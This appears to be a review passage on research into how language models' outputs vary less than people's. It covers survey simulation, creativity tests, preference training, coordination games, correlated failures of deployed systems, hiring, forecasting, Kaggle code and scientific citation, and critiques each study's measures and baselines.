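Models do much better when they describe a population than when they impersonate its members. Chen and colleagues asked the same models to give a probability for each option instead of a single answer. On the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. The divergence between a 60–40 split and a 50–50 split is about 0.007. On the World Values Survey, it fell from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04 for the three models that gave usable answers. The models can therefore report much of the variety that their single answers lack. But demographic characteristics still explained too much of the variation in the models' answers, and percentages for each question do not show which opinions occur together in the same person.

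Bang and colleagues built lasting differences into the descriptions of simulated people, with some success. They gave each simulated person a level of political engagement, a set of values, and issues on which the person departs from the party line. They also adjusted the answers to match published totals for each party. With Qwen, correlations between unrelated issues fell to 1.1 times the human level on one survey, while the answers stayed about as stable as people's. At a given level of reliability, the method reproduced people's correlations better than six alternatives did in all six combinations of survey and open-weight model. Its errors were still larger than the differences between two human samples, and the gains with GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed.

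Results for consumer choices were more mixed. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In the experiment, 52 people chose among three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions. The best model's brand choices had an average divergence of 0.014 from people's, compared with 0.074 for a baseline that assumed the same overall mix of choices under every promotion. The model had therefore captured how people respond to particular offers, but it was helped by a prompt that gave each person's prior brand preferences as percentages.

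The number of packs was much harder to simulate. The model with the most accurate averages was off by 0.7 packs, but its distributions were 1.8 packs from people's by the Wasserstein distance. The best model on that measure was 1.5 packs away, while using the same overall human distribution for every promotion gave a distance of only 0.6. Moon and colleagues also found that telling models to reason before answering made the fit worse, perhaps because writing a justification commits a model to one answer.

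The most favorable evidence on whether models' answers vary as much as people's comes from Taiwan. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models a person's answers to 28 questions from an election survey, along with five demographic characteristics, and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. Two of the models kept about 85 percent of the human standard deviation, and the third kept 67 percent. The best model predicted 52 percent of answers exactly, while always choosing the most common answer would have predicted 47 percent.

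Ku and colleagues trained a random forest on other respondents to the same survey. It predicted 58 percent of answers correctly but kept only 72 percent of their spread. They conclude that spread is lost partly because any method must predict answers from limited information. This is a fair point about prediction, but a random forest is designed to pick the most likely answer, not to reproduce the variety in a population, so keeping more of the spread than a random forest does is a modest achievement.

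The 28 answers cannot be credited with all of the improvement over the Singapore study, because the surveys, questions and models also differed, and Ku and colleagues told the models how the whole population had answered each question. The average of 85 percent also covers large differences between questions. The two better models' answers varied more than people's did on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification. But they kept only 32 and 44 percent of the human standard deviation on whether it would be good to have a strong leader who could ignore parliament and elections.

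## Experiments on the variety of texts, ideas and choices

Researchers can measure the variety of answers to a multiple-choice survey question by counting how often people choose each option. Stories and advice have no fixed options, so researchers first have to decide when two texts count as alike. Some of the best-known findings about language models change depending on that decision.

### How to measure the variety of texts

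The most common measure is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, none with a clear meaning. But suppose an embedding had just four numbers, which measured how much a text concerns time, water, theft and cooking. "Time is a river" might be (3, 2, 0, 0), another river metaphor (3, 3, 0, 0), "time is a thief" (3, 0, 2, 0), and a soup recipe (0, 1, 0, 4).

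| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two river metaphors | 0.98 |
| River metaphor and thief metaphor | 0.69 |
| River metaphor and soup recipe | 0.13 |

The river and the thief are different ideas, but they score 0.69 because both texts are about time.

Other measures compare wording. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BLEU uses short runs of identical words. Researchers compare syntax by measuring how often texts use nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The Jaccard index compares two sets by dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. If one program uses sorting and recursion and another uses sorting and a lookup table, their index is 1/3.

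A more direct approach is to sort answers by idea and calculate the effective number of ideas, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits. Ecologists use the same measure for species and call it Hill–Shannon diversity. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4. If one of the four makes up 85 percent of the answers and the others 5 percent each, the number falls to 1.8. The weakness is that a person or a model has to decide which answers express the same idea.

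*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked such measures against people's judgments. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of model answers, with three ratings per pair, first for overall similarity and later for meaning and form separately. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, and matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the annotators rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

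Ninety pairs is a small sample, and the researchers had edited some of them to vary the form. Still, a high embedding score is weak evidence that two answers would seem the same to a reader.

### Creativity tests for models and people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. In the first, respondents list creative uses for a common object, such as a fork. In the second, they are given a starting word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. In the third, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Models from one company may resemble one another, so the main comparison used seven models from seven companies. The table gives the average embedding distance (1 minus the similarity) between two respondents.

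| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people. They scored slightly higher at thinking of uses for objects and listing unrelated nouns, and slightly lower at producing word chains. Their lack of variety appears only when their answers are compared with one another.

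Some of the gap may come from phrasing, because models tend to word their answers in similar ways. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses of objects, the gap between models and people shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. They call the effect of phrasing small, but since the gap halved, phrasing could account for a good part of it on this test. Phrasing is less likely to explain the gap on the other two tests, where everyone answers with single words.

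The reported p-values, one of which is about 10⁻⁸⁰, make the result look more certain than it is. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model belongs to six of them, so the distances are not independent observations. The size of the gap and its recurrence in all three tests are better evidence.

Using models from different companies added almost no variety. On an expanded version of the object test, five of Meta's Llama models differed from one another by 0.441 on average, compared with 0.445 for the unrelated models.

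Crowd workers may use chatbots, which would make people look more uniform than they are. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspected bots, then compared the remaining answers with answers people gave in person before chatbots became common, and found broadly similar variety. Their tests were in English, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with about 90 human answers in each language it covers. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language and on every measure.

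### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its missing baseline

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the most influential study of the subject, gathered 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. It gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. It collected no human answers. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers matched word for word, including a motto that two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote for a self-help page.

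Random pairs of answers, nearly all to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2, so 0.8 looks extraordinary by comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a language and often a length. In the example above, the thief is a better comparison for the river metaphor than the soup recipe is. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

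Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used the original answers of 43 models to measure the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified different ideas by grouping the embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a Claude model label the idea in each answer. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with at least 61 percent of the pairs in the original study.

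Some excess similarity remains, but much of what looked like uniform thinking comes from answering the same question. Hard benchmark questions also make unrelated models look alike, because the models fail on the same ones. The 61 percent figure is for pairs of answers from the same model, so the excess is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models agree.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers form two groups on a two-dimensional chart of the embeddings, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the metaphors themselves, the river appeared in 90 percent of the original answers and weaving in only 3 percent, alongside many rare comparisons. This corrects the description of two main metaphors, but the models look hardly more varied because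 most answers still use the river.

Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so other requests may produce less repetition. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so nobody can tell whether 90 percent is too many without human answers for comparison. The researchers tried to collect human answers from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

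### Counting claims and comparing them with the web

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) used web pages as its baseline. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with the same 200 prompts for each topic. A language model then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims about the world. Software put two claims in the same group if each implied the other, as "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" do. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims for each topic.

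Wright and colleagues estimated how much of each source's full range of claims its sample covered, then trimmed the models' samples to the same coverage. Drawing the same number of claims from every source would have understated the variety of the more varied sources, because their rare claims take longer to turn up. The web pages could not always be matched this way because their coverage was often lower, so the results probably understate the variety of the web.

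Even so, every model made a narrower range of claims than the top 40 Google results. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the web pages. The web pages were therefore 18.7 percent more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 16 percent less varied than the web pages. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release about the study, mistakenly gives the second figure as 18.7 percent. Few people read 40 pages on a topic or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways, so the comparison shows the range available to a whole population but not how much variety any one person encounters.

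The study also found that newer models tended to make more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen. Giving models search results added about 657 effective claims to an average of 940. The gain was larger for American topics than for those of many other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States.

Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues suspect this is because larger models memorize more. Another possible explanation is that smaller models make more things up, which would raise their measured variety because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones.

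### Preference training as a cause of narrow output

Comparing models with people shows that models vary less, but doesn't explain why. To look for the cause, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared models' output with human writing that was probably in their training data. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, they define generative monoculture as output that varies less than this source material in some chosen respect, such as sentiment.

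For 742 books, they took ten reviews each from Goodreads and had several models write up to ten of their own. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books for which more than 95 percent of reviews were positive. With at most ten reviews per book, this means that every review was positive.

| Source of reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
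| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 before further training | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 trained on example conversations) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (with preference training) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Llama 2, which was trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant, wrote reviews that were nearly as mixed as people's. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat were both built from it, so most of the narrowing must have come from what developers did afterward. Comparing the two does not fully isolate the effect of preference training, because they also learned from different examples. Vicuna learned from conversations with ChatGPT, which had received preference training, so it may have indirectly picked up some of the effect.

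Wu and colleagues then tested whether users could restore the variety. Asking Llama 2 Chat to review each book as a particular person reduced the share of books with only positive reviews from 82 to 58 percent. Raising the temperature also helped somewhat, but the text soon became incoherent. At a temperature of 1.5 with no limit on unlikely words, only about half of the reviews passed a coherence test. Starting at an extremely high temperature and lowering it over the first 50 word fragments did not fully restore the variety either.

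Narrow output can be an advantage when some answers are better than others. On 100 programming problems, the correct solutions from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a smaller range of algorithms than people's did. But the models were right more than twice as often as people, and their programs ran faster.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Qiu and colleagues provide newer evidence from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI published versions from successive stages of training. After both had learned from example answers, the average embedding distance between models was 0.252. Preference training reduced it to 0.172, and training on tasks with checkable answers then reduced it to 0.164. The models also came to share more wording and sentence-level content. Their use of headings, opening lines and closing lines diverged, so they converged more in content than in presentation.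 Because the same institute developed both, similar training data may explain part of the convergence.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) also reviews evidence that training on human feedback reduces stylistic variety. But this stage of training may not always matter most. According to Qiu and colleagues, Constantinos Karouzos and colleagues found in 2026 that variety collapsed at different stages depending on the training data and the order of training.

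### People who write with a model

In a story-writing trial published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested whether a model's narrow output carries over to its users' work. According to Wenger and Kenett, writers who had help from GPT-4 produced more creative stories than those who worked alone, but their stories were also more alike. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, even though the stories as a group became less varied.

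All the assisted writers used the same model, so the trial could not show whether a choice of models would have kept the stories varied. Wenger and Kenett designed a study with this question in mind and found that unrelated models differ only slightly more than models from the same family. This suggests that a choice of models would not help much, although nobody in their study wrote with a model.

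Many people use models to polish a finished draft rather than to find ideas. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, simulated this with 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to edit the texts, for example by rephrasing them or correcting their grammar. They then scored the complexity of each text's language and compared the spread of scores before and after editing.

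Sourati and colleagues report that the variance fell by 21 to 50 percent wherever the change was statistically significant, which is a reduction of about 11 to 29 percent in the standard deviation. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased the stories. But when the same model corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by about 23 percent. This increase was not significant in their main test, although the confidence interval they give for it excludes a change of zero. The effect of editing therefore depends on the model, the instruction and the kind of text.

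The edited texts had nearly the same embeddings as the originals, with 87 percent of similarity scores above 0.95. Sourati and colleagues take this as evidence that the meaning survived, but such scores are weak evidence that particular details did. Classifiers were worse at predicting authors' age, politics or personality from the edited texts, and their predictions shifted toward older, male and politically liberal authors.

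Writers in this experiment could not reject edits, so it shows what happens when people accept everything a model proposes. Sourati and colleagues also found that the variance in complexity of published stories, local news and abstracts declined after ChatGPT's release, although in abstracts it was already declining.

### Choices when being different pays

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues had people and 16 models play coordination games in which they named something, such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. In one version, any valid answer earned the reward. In another, players had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and in a third, they had to give a different one. People played with other people, and models with copies of themselves.

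When rewarded for matching, copies of a model gave the same answer 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When rewarded for differing, copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for people. The models did respond to the reward for differing, since they matched less often than they did without a reward.

In theory, giving different answers is the easier task. A player who picks at random from n possible answers has a 1 in n chance of matching any partner, or 3.8 percent for the letters of the alphabet. Players who cannot pick at random can still succeed if they reason differently from their partners, but copies of a model reason alike and are poor at picking at random. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but a copy that reasons the same way is likely to choose the same obscure thing.

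The models were better at differing when they first listed many valid answers and then chose one at random, which suggests that they could produce enough answers but did not otherwise use them. A higher temperature also helped them differ but made them worse at matching. People were still better at differing at every temperature tested, and when models were partnered with different models.

Because two answers either match or they don't, these results do not depend on an embedding model or on anyone's opinion of what counts as the same idea. The drawback is that naming a city is a very different task from writing a story.

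### Similar content in different forms

Texts are alike or different in many ways at once, which is why Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures to compare the answers of 18 models to 279 open-ended requests. They put the measures on a common scale with this score:

score = (R − B) / (R − W)

R is the average distance between random answers from the whole collection, B is the distance between different models' answers to the same request, and W is the distance between one model's own answers to the same request. The score is 1 when different models' answers to a request are no further apart than one model's own answers, and 0 when they are as far apart as random answers.

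| Measure | Within a model (W) | Between models (B) | Random (R) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.51 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Opening line | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models produce similar ideas in different words. Each model also has its own patterns, such as how it begins and ends an answer.

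The score for embeddings is high partly because random answers are mostly about different topics and therefore very far apart, which is also the problem with *Artificial Hivemind*. If R were 0.3, as it might be for different ideas about the same topic, the same values of B and W would give a score of only 0.62. Answers from two models were also 74 percent farther apart than two answers from the same model, so the models' content is similar but not interchangeable.

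The choice of measure matters even more for trends. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families, one per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The table shows how the distance between models changed over that period.

| Measure | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | +9.6% |
| ROUGE-L | +3.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
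| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Closing line | +169.0% |

Different companies' models appear to be growing more alike when compared by embeddings, but less alike when compared by matching sentences or vocabulary. On most measures, models grew more repetitive but less like one another. The models in this comparison were fairly small, and their sizes varied from year to year, so the trend may not hold for the leading commercial systems. The finding that people vary more than models is better supported, because it appears both in embedding distances and in exact matches between answers.

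This growing repetition and Wright and colleagues' finding that newer models make more varied claims can both be true, because the two studies prompted the models differently. Qiu and colleagues repeated the same request, whereas Wright and colleagues asked about each topic in 200 different ways. Newer models may give a more predictable answer to any one question but adjust more to how the user phrases it. If so, the added variety would mainly benefit people who ask in their own words.

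Attempts to make models' answers more varied can also succeed on one measure and fail on another. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, using both a plain prompt and one that cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés. With the poet prompt, the number of dimensions over which the embeddings spread rose from about 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts meant to encourage creative solutions similarly made individual ideas more novel, but the models' proposals still clustered around digital technology.

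## Observation of deployed systems and of the scientific literature

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and examined models' raw output. In ordinary use, people choose their own tasks and can ignore a model's suggestions. Researchers who study real decisions and published work can therefore see whether sameness persists in ordinary use. But many other things change at the same time, so each pattern they find has several possible explanations.

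### Items that every commercial system got wrong

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, analyzed nine commercial services from before ChatGPT. The services came from six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three classified the emotion in photographs of faces, three recognized spoken words, and three classified texts as positive or negative. The study used answers that other researchers had collected by running the services on the same eleven test datasets each year from 2020 to 2022.

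On 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the three speech services failed 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent of the time. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent. In every dataset, joint failures were more common than they would have been if the services had failed independently. Toups and colleagues describe a danger to people whom no available product serves, but their data are test items, and they did not follow real customers from one service to the next.

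Later improvements rarely corrected mistakes that all three services shared. When a service improved from one year to the next, items that both rivals also got wrong made up an average of 27 percent of its earlier mistakes but only 10 percent of its corrections. A service was thus roughly three times as likely to correct a mistake that at least one rival had avoided as one that both rivals shared. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service became 2.5 percentage points more accurate on a set of Chinese reviews. It corrected 78 mistakes that both rivals shared but made 78 new ones on reviews that both rivals already got wrong.

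As with the benchmarks, the services could fail together because some items are harder than others. This could also explain the pattern of improvements, because a slightly better service will correct its easier mistakes first. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could reproduce the joint failures if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme.

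Ten people had labeled each face in one dataset, and the services failed together more often on faces that the labelers disagreed about. But joint failures were more common than expected even when the labelers agreed, so ambiguity explains only part of the pattern.

Image difficulty explained more of the shared failures in a test with 656 photographs of skin lesions, where biopsies supplied the correct answers. On the images that two dermatologists both judged correctly, two medical models failed together no more often than they would if their errors were independent. The dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models', so replacing the models with people would not necessarily have given patients more independent opinions. However, the models' joint failures exceeded the rate expected from independent errors by the most on the darkest skin, at 8.2 percentage points, while the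 dermatologists' excess did not vary significantly with skin tone.

### Applicants whom one vendor's models all rejected

The 2026 hiring study mentioned earlier followed real people across employers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. The researchers counted applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

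Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42 percent of its applicants, the average rate, about 3 percent would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received none, compared with about 0.02 percent by the same rough calculation. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the observed figures.

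These applicants may have been a poor fit for the jobs they chose, since the researchers had no measure of their ability. To examine this, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so none was rejected by every model. But when the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of jobs, people needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

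For comparison, the researchers also looked at employers that did not all use the same vendor. In an earlier experiment, Patrick Kline and colleagues had sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what would be expected if the employers had decided independently.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so even employers who agreed completely about what makes a good applicant would have had little reason to prefer the same ones. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants whom several unrelated vendors assessed. The shared games also complicate the comparison because the vendor reused a person's results for up to 330 days. One bad performance could therefore count against an applicant at several employers, even if their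 models weighed the results differently.

### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

Even if models share errors, people may not adopt them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether they do on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula for the effective number of estimates, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

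That correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models have in common, because an unexpected outcome makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses, and each gives a probability that differs from 50 percent by an independent random amount, typically 20 points. Measured against the outcomes, their errors will correlate at 0.86. Unexpected outcomes probably don't explain all of the correlation on Metaculus, since the human crowd there was much more accurate than the models. But people could follow the news, while the models received only each question's title and background. The 0.77 therefore reflects both shared habits of judgment and missing information. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier work on human crowds, but did not calculate the correlation among individual Metaculus forecasters on the same questions.

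To look for influence on people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after February 1, 2023. The crowd tended to move toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models can both approach the truth without influencing each other, so Spiro used this regression:

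change in crowd forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, so the crowd moved 2.3 percent of the way toward the models' forecast, in addition to its movement toward the truth. If the crowd had said 40 percent and the models 60 percent, this would be a shift of about half a percentage point. The confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are consistent with either no influence or a modest one. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect an effect of this size, but the study's standard error implies about 1,300.

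A more serious problem is that none of the three tested models existed in February 2023, so the forecasters could not have consulted them. At most, the test could have detected the influence of ChatGPT in its first months, on a site that attracts unusually skilled forecasters. It has little bearing on what happened after people began to use these tools routinely.

Spiro also compared average errors by topic. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's errors already varied by topic much as the models' did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases. This is plausible, but the correlation rests on five topics. If technology questions resolved "no" unusually often, people and models would both appear too optimistic about technology. The correlation fell to −0.28 after ChatGPT's release, but with so few questions and topics, chance could easily explain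 the drop.

### Program code and the number 42

Spiro had only two observations per question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, by Gordon Burtch of Boston University, tracks the use of 42 as a random seed over seven years in 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 Kaggle contests. Among programs that set a random seed, the share using 42 rose by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by about 1.2 points a month afterward. (The paper's text gives the later figure as 0.92, but in the regression 0.92 is the increase over the earlier rate.) By May 2026 the share had reached 92 percent.

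Burtch measured the programs' style by comparing the names and commands in them, and their approach by using an embedding model built for code. In a test on artificial programs, the style measure grouped programs by the names they used, and the approach measure grouped them by the method they implemented. The average distance in style between entries to the same contest was 0.78 at ChatGPT's release and fell by about 0.0017 a month afterward. Variable names, libraries and routine commands for handling data converged, but the choice of machine-learning algorithms did not.

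The evidence weakened several other explanations for why programs became more alike. Style also converged among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Burtch excluded programs that people had openly copied from others, and adjusting for changes in the contests' subjects made little difference.

The evidence that approaches stayed varied is less certain. The estimated monthly change in distance was −0.0007, but the confidence interval, from −0.0021 to 0.0006, includes a decline as fast as the one in style. A second measure, the number of independent directions in which programs vary, gives better support because it fell clearly for style but not for approach.

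Burtch also trained a classifier to recognize comments written by AI. In contests where the share of AI-labeled programs was 10 percentage points higher, style distance was 0.017 lower and approach distance was 0.009 lower. Both associations were statistically significant, so approaches may have converged slightly where people used AI most.

Similar programs can also fail together. Kaggle scores entries on public test data during a contest and on hidden data at the end. Across 129 contests, those with more similar programs tended to have larger drops from public to hidden scores, mainly among the contests with the worst drops. The task could cause both the similarity and the drops, because some tasks may lead to similar programs and also make it easy to tune them too closely to the public data.

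### What dates and comparison groups add

ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once, so a change after November 2022 could also reflect new software libraries, different contest rules or anything else that changed around that time. A group that did not adopt AI can show how much would have changed anyway. For example, researchers could measure how similar students' essays are before and after some schools provide a writing assistant, and compare the change with that at schools that do not provide one.

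| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with the assistant | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Schools without it | 0.40 | 0.47 | +0.07 |

Comparing the two rows suggests that the assistant accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.10 increase in the first row. An analyst who saw only that row would attribute the whole increase to the assistant. The comparison assumes that the two groups of schools would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This is doubtful if the schools that adopted the assistant were already changing faster, which measurements from several earlier years could show. If students at the other schools use chatbots at home, the comparison will understate the effect.

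If schools adopt the assistant in different years and their essays become more alike soon after each adoption, a single outside event is unlikely to be the cause. Researchers still have to know who used the tool, and classifiers like Burtch's provide only a rough estimate, since people can delete or rewrite an AI's comments.

### Narrower topics in AI-assisted science

The largest study of scientific literature compares papers that used AI with papers that did not. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained for the task identified 310,957 of them as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Most of the period predates chatbots, and the common methods include older ones such as support vector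 machines, which learn to sort data into categories. The results for the years since 2023 are similar but preliminary.

The researchers represented each paper with an embedding and measured the diameter of the space that random batches of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers covered a narrower range in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes this as a narrowing of the range of topics that science studies overall. But this difference between the two groups does not show that science as a whole covers a narrower range than before, and AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total.

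Even the difference between the groups might not be specific to AI. Papers that use any one family of methods share technical terms and cite similar earlier work, which brings their embeddings closer together even when they study different things. Papers that use electron microscopes, for example, might also cover less ground than all other papers. Comparing AI papers with papers that use another widely adopted method would show how much of the narrowing is specific to AI.

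Hao and colleagues favor the availability of data as an explanation for the narrowing. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity or funding. This fits the "monoculture of knowing" that Messeri and Crockett warned about, in which researchers favor questions that their tools can handle. It is different from many people sharing one model's errors, because the papers used many different algorithms. The simulated research communities described earlier suggest how such narrowing could slow discovery, but Hao's data do not show whether it did.

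The study also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as scientists crowding around popular problems without engaging with one another's work. But they found that the papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46 percent wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper. A biologist and a geologist who use the same algorithm have little reason to cite each other, so the lower citation rate could partly reflect a method's usefulness across many fields.

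Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of this gap is expected, because a scientist who publishes more has more chances to write at least one AI paper. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that using AI caused it. If using AI advances careers, scientists have a reason to adopt it even if their field becomes narrower.

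### Which papers models choose to cite

It is hard to tell from citation records whether a language model narrows scientists' reading, because famous papers are also easier to find. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed fame and search rankings in a controlled test. They gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random sets of 30 real papers from a pool of 120 on one machine-learning technique. The models saw the real titles and abstracts with invented authors and no citation counts, and could cite at most ten papers in a short review or opinion piece.

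Each model's twelve most-cited papers received 23 to 30 percent of its citations, compared with 15.6 percent under random choice. Depending on the model, 2 to 20 papers received no citations, although each appeared in about 30 sets. The models mostly favored the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their preferences. Models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company.

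Using several models helped little. An even mixture of all eleven removed 28 percent of the excess overlap between reading lists. The best mixture removed about 45 percent, but the least concentrated model alone removed about 40 percent.

The preferences came mainly from the papers' content. When the researchers moved titles and abstracts to different entries in the list, the models' preferences moved with them, and rewording the abstracts barely changed the choices. The models tended to favor work on core methods over applications. They may have learned scientists' existing citation habits or developed similar criteria for what deserves citing, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

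Eight human experts who saw some of the same sets showed no detectable shared preference. Alemohammad and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' agreement does not simply reflect relevance. But one expert completed 41 of the 53 human lists, so the result mostly shows that this person did not keep choosing the same papers, and it is weak evidence about how much experts differ from one another. It is also not obvious that good citation means choosing almost at random. The researchers did not observe which suggestions real authors would accept, so the effect on published reading lists is unknown.

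### Measurements that researchers seldom check

Research can also become uniform when researchers all study the same subject. The Living Library's *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, an extract from a 2026 comment in *Communications Psychology*, argues that psychologists are converging on AI as a topic and on similar ways of framing, investigating and evaluating questions about it. New technologies attract attention, so a rise in AI studies does not show that psychology's methods have narrowed. Testing that would require comparing the variety of methods in AI studies with the variety in earlier surges of interest, such as brain imaging.

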